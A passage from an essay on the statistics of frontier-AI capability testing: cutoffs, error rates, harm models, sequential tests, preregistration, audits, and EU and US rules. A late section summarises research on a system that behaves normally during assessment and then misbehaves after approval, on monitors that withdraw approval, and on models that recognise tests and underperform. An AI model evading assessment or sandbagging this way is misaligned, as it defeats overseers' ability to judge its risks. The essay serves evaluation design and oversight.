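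### The price of caution

Every rule that makes missed crossings rarer without adding evidence makes false alarms more common. This table gives the chance that a developer clears a model on a test with a 50% cutoff. Each task is run once, and the confidence-bound rule uses a one-sided 95% bound:

| True success rate | Point estimate, 42 tasks | Confidence bound, 42 tasks | Confidence bound, 168 tasks | Confidence bound, 420 tasks |
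|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Over 99% | 84% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 35% | 98% | 61% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 40% | 93% | 34% | 80% | 99% |
| 45% | 79% | 15% | 32% | 63% |
| 50% | 56% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 55% | 31% | 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

With 42 tasks, switching from the point estimate to the confidence bound reduces the share of models with a true rate of 55% that a developer misses from almost a third to about one in a hundred. But it also raises the share of models with a true rate of 40% that get unnecessary safeguards from 7% to two-thirds. With 168 tasks, the confidence bound adds unnecessary safeguards to a fifth of those models. For a model with a true rate of 45%, the developer would need about 850 tasks to have a 90% chance of avoiding unnecessary safeguards, which is more than SWE-bench Verified contains.

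For automated tests, this seems a reasonable trade-off. Writing a few hundred good tasks is hard, but a company that trains frontier models has the resources to do it and can reuse many of the tasks on later models. The unnecessary safeguards are also less of a burden once a developer has built them for another model.

Even if AI help made no difference, a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues would need about 365 people per group to have a good chance of ruling out a doubling. Few developers will run a trial that size for each new model. Under a reversed burden of proof, models tested in smaller trials would nearly always be treated as having crossed the biological threshold, so developers might as well skip the trial and apply the safeguards from the start.

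That policy may be right for protections that impose little burden and are already in place. It would be much harder to justify if failing to clear a model meant halting its development, or if the safeguards kept biologists and security researchers from doing useful work. A developer in that position will also be tempted to move the cutoff. Raising it from 50% to 60% would clear Opus 4 under the confidence-bound rule, and the developer could still say that it had allowed for error.

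## Choosing the cutoff and running the test

None of these decision rules helps a developer choose the cutoff. Moving it from 50% to 60% can change more verdicts than switching formulas, so the developer needs a reason for the number it picks. It could, for example, set the cutoff at the score above which a model would cause more harm than people should accept.

### A cutoff based on harm

Anterola and colleagues set up this calculation for cyberattacks. They divide attacks into ten pathways, from mass phishing to attacks on a whole country, and estimate the expected yearly harm from each one as

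N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm done by each success. AI can add harm by increasing any of the three.

They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and divide that sum among the pathways. Ransomware attacks on large companies account for $100 billion of it, from 50,000 attempts a year, of which half succeed at a cost of $4 million each. They then assume that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add 10% more attempts. For the success rate of those extra attempts they use 60%, because the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 runs. The added harm is

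0.10 × 50,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

Across all ten pathways, the total is $67.9 billion.

The formula also works backwards. Suppose people should accept at most $1 billion a year of added harm from this pathway. The highest acceptable success rate is then

$1 billion / (0.10 × 50,000 × $4 million) = 5%

and a developer could use 5% as its cutoff on the simulated network. Anterola and colleagues don't set their own cutoff this way, and it is easy to see why once the inputs change:

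| Assumption | Resulting cutoff |
|---|---|
| As above | 5% |
| Cybercrime costs $100 billion a year | 25% |
| Cybercrime costs $1 trillion a year | 2.5% |
| AI adds 2% more attempts | 25% |
| AI adds 50% more attempts | 1% |
| Acceptable harm is $500 million a year | 2.5% |

The $100 billion and $1 trillion figures are the ends of the 90% interval around the original damage estimate, so both are plausible. If cybercrime costs $100 billion and AI adds only 2% more attempts, even a model that succeeded every time would stay under the limit.

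The success rate is uncertain too. The exact 95% interval for 6 successes in 10 runs is 26% to 88%, which puts the added harm from this pathway between about $5 billion and $18 billion. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the success rate by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of an attack. This gave 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60% from the runs, and they don't resolve the discrepancy.

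A bigger problem with using the total is that nearly three-quarters of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing and other fairly unskilled crime, which the simulated network test doesn't measure. In this calculation, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion of harm, so no cutoff on that test could bring the total below $1 billion. Limiting access to vetted users lowers the estimate to $0.32 billion, though that figure depends on guesses about how well the vetting works. The calculation also leaves out any benefit from defenders using the same model.

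Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative and say that their proposed cutoff does not depend on the dollar figures. They would require stronger safeguards once a model completes the simulated attack even once, given a fixed budget of 100 million tokens and a number of runs chosen in advance. Formally, the lower end of the exact interval must be above zero.

A single success always meets that condition, since the interval for 1 success in 10 runs starts at about 0.25%. The interval therefore adds no protection against a fluke, although a full 32-step attack is unlikely to be one. Missed crossings are a bigger concern, because a model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all ten runs about 60% of the time. The developer would need 59 runs to bring the chance of a miss below 5%, so the rule needs to set a minimum number of runs, not just a fixed number.

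The rule also became outdated quickly. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both met it in April 2026, and by December OpenAI's best models were taking over a harder network in every completed run. Anterola and colleagues expected to need higher levels, and they suggest adding them for finding new flaws and breaking into hardened targets.

The harm model is useful even though it can't supply a precise cutoff. A developer that publishes its estimates of N, P and h gives critics something specific to dispute. It also learns which estimate to improve first, which here is probably the number of extra attacks.

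### Why biology has no number

Researchers studying cybercrime can check their inputs against breach reports and victim surveys, but Anterola and colleagues found nothing comparable for biological weapons. The number of attempted sophisticated attacks is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a full attack succeeds, and the harm is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but they have no record of attacks to check their estimates against.

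The available tests also measure the wrong stages of an attack. Anterola and colleagues split an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, formulating it, delivering it and evading detection. The chance that the attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each stage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 50% chance of planning an attack correctly and a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing the other stages. A model that made the planning perfect would only double the overall chance, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000. A model that helped with the physical work might raise it much further, but no test that developers share measures formulation or delivery well.

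A group can also complete some stages in more than one way. If it has two independent ways to acquire materials, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%. A calculation that includes only one of them makes the attack look harder than it is.

Anterola and colleagues therefore describe the cutoff they would like to have, although the expert estimates it requires don't exist yet. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates into a range of possible uplift ratios. Safeguards would apply if the 90th percentile of that range were above a preset figure, such as 2, and the help were concentrated in the stages that now hold attackers back. This means accepting at most a 10% chance that the ratio is over 2, which suits a developer that considers a missed crossing nine times as bad as a false alarm.

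Declining to give a number seems right, given how little evidence there is. Cutoffs like Anthropic's ratio of 2 are therefore conventions for now. They may be sensible, but nobody has shown that a model with a ratio of 1.9 does acceptably little harm.

### Measuring a jump in progress

Automated AI research has no single route to harm, so Anterola and colleagues measure the speed of progress instead. They take a model's score on an index that combines many benchmarks, subtract the score of an earlier model from the same company, and divide by the time between the two releases. A company crosses the threshold if this speed is at least five times its historical rate, measured over at least three months.

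The figure of five comes from OpenAI's "Critical" level, which involves producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the usual time. Three months at five times the normal speed adds (5 − 1) × ¼, or one year, of progress. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of speed, which adds the same amount if it lasts a year.

They try the test on Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index. Opus 4.5 had scored 145 on it 134 days earlier, so the rate of progress was about 43.6 points a year. For the historical rate, they use the 16 points Anthropic gained in the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or about 16.4 points a year. The ratio of the two rates is 2.66, well short of five.

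That ratio depends on four scores, which Anterola and colleagues read off a PDF and report without error bars. If each score had a standard error of two points, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 1.6 to 4.3. The data would probably still support the conclusion that progress was less than five times as fast, but they could not show whether its pace had doubled, which is Anthropic's own threshold.

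The method is to fit a trend line through many models, but the worked example uses only two. Using eight evenly spaced models over the same 357 days would reduce the error in the historical rate by only about a quarter. Doubling the period would halve the error, but a longer period might include years when progress was slower.

The result also depends on which earlier model the company uses for comparison. The ratio rises to 3.3 when measured from Opus 4.6, which was released 61 days before Mythos Preview. The three-month rule excludes that comparison, but a company could lower its own ratio by delaying a release. A company that permanently tripled its speed would gain two extra years of progress every year without ever reaching a ratio of five. The test is lenient because Anterola and colleagues intend it as a minimum that every company could accept.

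### Writing the plan first

Once a developer has a cutoff, however it chose it, it can run the test in a way that makes the result hard to dispute. Medical researchers register the plan for a trial before they recruit anyone, so that they can't choose the most convenient analysis afterwards. An AI developer could do the same before anyone tests the model. The plan should include:

- the tasks, or the rule for drawing them at random from a larger pool, and how graders will score them;
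- the cutoff and the reason for it;
- the tools, token budget and specialist time for elicitation, with a rule for when to stop, such as a week of work that adds less than one point on separate practice tasks;
- the decision rule, the method for combining tests, and the treatment of crashed runs and refusals;
- what the developer will do after each possible verdict.

Some plans will contain mistakes. If a task proves impossible because of a software bug, the developer should fix the bug and publish the result both with and without that task. It shouldn't look for bugs only after a high score.

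The plan also has to say how many tasks there will be. The developer can calculate this from the errors it is willing to accept. Let c be the cutoff and p the true success rate of a model that it wants to be able to clear. It needs about

n = ((z₁ × √(c(1 − c)) + z₂ × √(p(1 − p))) / (c − p))²

tasks. For a 5% chance of clearing a model exactly at the cutoff, z₁ is 1.645. For a 90% chance of clearing the safer model, z₂ is 1.28. With a cutoff of 50%, the developer needs about 91 tasks to clear a model whose true rate is 35%.

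Tests cannot practically distinguish failure rates that are very close together. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculates that, under strict error limits, distinguishing a failure rate of 45% from one of 46% would take about 22,900 trials on average. The experiment in question had allotted 40. Distinguishing 45% from 55% under the same limits would take about 230.

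### Checking the results as they arrive

A fixed number of tasks is wasteful when a model is far below the cutoff. Developers will also want to look at the early results, which is dangerous with ordinary methods. If a developer recalculated the usual 95% bound after every task and stopped as soon as the bound fell below the cutoff, then given enough tasks, the developer would eventually clear a model exactly at the cutoff.

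Sequential tests avoid this problem. Singh uses one based on the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one success rate explains the results than another does. For a cutoff of 50% and a comparison rate of 35%, the procedure is simple enough to do by hand:

1. Start with a running total of 1.
2. Multiply it by 1.3 whenever the model fails a task, and by 0.7 whenever it succeeds.
3. Clear the model if the total reaches 20.

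A failure is 1.3 times as likely at a true success rate of 35% as at 50% (0.65 / 0.50), and a success is 0.7 times as likely (0.35 / 0.50).

If the true rate is 50%, the total is equally likely to rise or fall by 30% at each step, so its average stays at 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can reach 20 at most one time in 20. Ville's inequality extends this to the whole sequence, so the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often the developer checks it or when the developer stops the test. For a more capable model, the chance is even lower.

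A model with a true rate of 30% would need about 40 tasks on average before the developer could clear it. At 35% it would need about 70, compared with 91 for the fixed test, and at 40% it would need about 210. The test might never clear a model with a true rate between roughly 42% and 50%, even though that is under the cutoff. The plan should therefore set a maximum number of tasks, after which the developer treats the model as not cleared.

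The developer must also shuffle the tasks. If it put the hardest ones first, it could clear a model before reaching the ones the model can do.

### Sharing the work

Human trials are much more expensive than automated tests, so pooling matters more for them. Ruling out a doubling in a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues takes about 365 people per group, even if models make no difference. Four companies running separate two-group trials would therefore need 2,920 people. If they ran one joint trial with a shared control group of about 550 people, each company would need about 275 people using its model, for a total of roughly 1,650.

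One disadvantage is that an unlucky control group would distort all four verdicts in the same direction. The companies would also have to agree on the tasks, but that would make their results comparable for the first time.

After the test, the developer should publish every run, including abandoned ones, next to the plan. An outside body needs to check that the list is complete. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for such audits. The lowest matches the best current audits, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the methods for the top two levels don't exist yet.

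An auditor that depends on a company's fees has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues recommend exploring other ways to pay auditors, and a separate body to oversee them. An auditor would provide stronger evidence by running the test itself than by inspecting the company's records, because it would control which runs happen.

### What the rules require

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety and security chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted, comes closest to a statistical standard. Companies that sign it must apply an "appropriate" safety margin when they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for weak elicitation, improvements in the model after the assessment, and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The last requirement could be demanding, because a company would have to go back and check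 how accurate its past assessments were.

The Code does not specify how large the margin should be. It requires tests to have "internal validity" and gives large enough samples, statistical significance and statistical power as examples of how a company might show this, but it does not set a minimum sample size, an error rate or a level of power. A company can even express its final estimate of risk in words, such as "moderate".

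Other parts of the Code are more specific. Signatories must match the elicitation that the relevant attackers could manage. Twenty business days counts as enough time for most tests. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office all the relevant results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, although the public may see only a summary. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless they search for qualified ones and find none, or the new model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed.

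To use that last exemption, a company must show that the new model scores no higher than the older one on every relevant benchmark, within a "negligible margin of error". The older model must have been through a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out. This requirement prevents the gradual drift that can build up when a company compares each model only with the last. But the Code does not define "negligible", and the margin of error on a test with 42 tasks is substantial.

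Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with it. ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce the rules for these models, for instance by demanding information or recalling a model.

California's SB 53 leaves more to the companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that before releasing a frontier model, a developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators. The developer may redact its framework to protect trade secrets or security. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that the final law does not require the outside audits that earlier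 proposals included. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without such checks, the state may be able to enforce the law only in flagrant cases.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Anterola and colleagues describe both state laws as covering risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Those figures define a catastrophe, but neither law appears to specify how sure a developer must be that its model won't contribute to one. A developer in California could test a model on just ten tasks and still comply if its own framework allowed that.

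A regulator could require developers to state their error rates without dictating what those rates should be. A fixed rate might well suit one kind of test and make no sense for another. It may also be too early to set one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, describes a dilemma in which acting too early can entrench policies that don't work and waiting can leave people exposed. Under a disclosure rule, each company would have to publish its sample size, its cutoff, and its chance of missing a model that is over the line by a given amount. Companies could easily calculate these for most automated tests, and readers could see which companies relied on only ten runs.

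### Attackers who change their methods

A 5% error rate describes how often the same kind of test would err if the developer repeated it. Attackers aren't limited to the test's methods. They can spend months on a released model, build better tools for it, and look for requests that get around its safeguards.

Singh proves a version of this for an attacker who can interfere with an AI system both during its assessment and afterwards. The attacker does nothing until the system passes, then becomes active. Since the system behaves normally throughout the assessment, no statistical test can tell that anything is wrong. Over H later uses, the attacker can cause at least

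H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

additional failures on average, where p is the normal failure rate, v is the rate under attack, and γ is the chance that the assessment rejects a sound system. If failures rise from 5% to 50% and the assessment passes sound systems 95% of the time, 1,000 later uses would include about 430 additional failures. A stricter test doesn't lower that number unless it also rejects more sound systems.

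In simulations of robots working together, the attack caused the robots to get dangerously close to each other in 34 of 36 trials after approval. An AI agent doing banking tasks committed about two more security violations per four tasks with the attack than without it.

Singh's attacker is more powerful than most criminals, who have no access to a model before its release. But the result also applies loosely to capability tests, because a developer can only try the methods it knows about. A model that recognises tests and underperforms on them would create much the same problem.

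Continued observation helps because it leaves the attacker no safe time to start. When Singh added a monitor that could withdraw approval, violations fell from 12 to about 4 in every 24 opportunities, though the agent also carried out fewer tasks. For the same reason, Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true. The Code that Samwald and colleagues drafted also requires monitoring after release. Companies must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similar to a safe one. Companies normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

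### Cost and secrecy

Developers may object that all this takes too long. Twenty business days is a long time for a company that releases a model every few weeks, outside evaluators need staff to help them, and a rival that skips the work gets to market first.

Most of the delay affects models near the cutoff. A sequential test can clear a much weaker model in a few dozen tasks, and the developer can write the tasks and the plan while the model is still training. Computing costs are modest. Running the simulated network attack 59 times with 100 million tokens each would use 5.9 billion tokens, or about $30,000 at an assumed price of $5 per million. Large human trials are expensive, but a company that can't afford one can apply the safeguards without it. The problem of rivals is harder to answer, and is the best argument for putting the requirements into law.

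The other objection is the need for secrecy. Published questions can end up in a model's training data, a detailed biology test might help someone build a weapon, and developers have trade secrets to protect.

A developer can still commit to a plan by lodging the full version with an outside body and publishing only a digital fingerprint, which would no longer match the file if anyone changed a word. After the test, auditors can read everything while the public gets a redacted version. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their systems.

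Redactions can still remove the most important evidence, as happened with METR's assessment of Anthropic in October 2026. But publishing the number of tasks, the cutoff and the chance of missing a crossing would not help an attacker make a virus, so a company has little reason to keep those figures secret.
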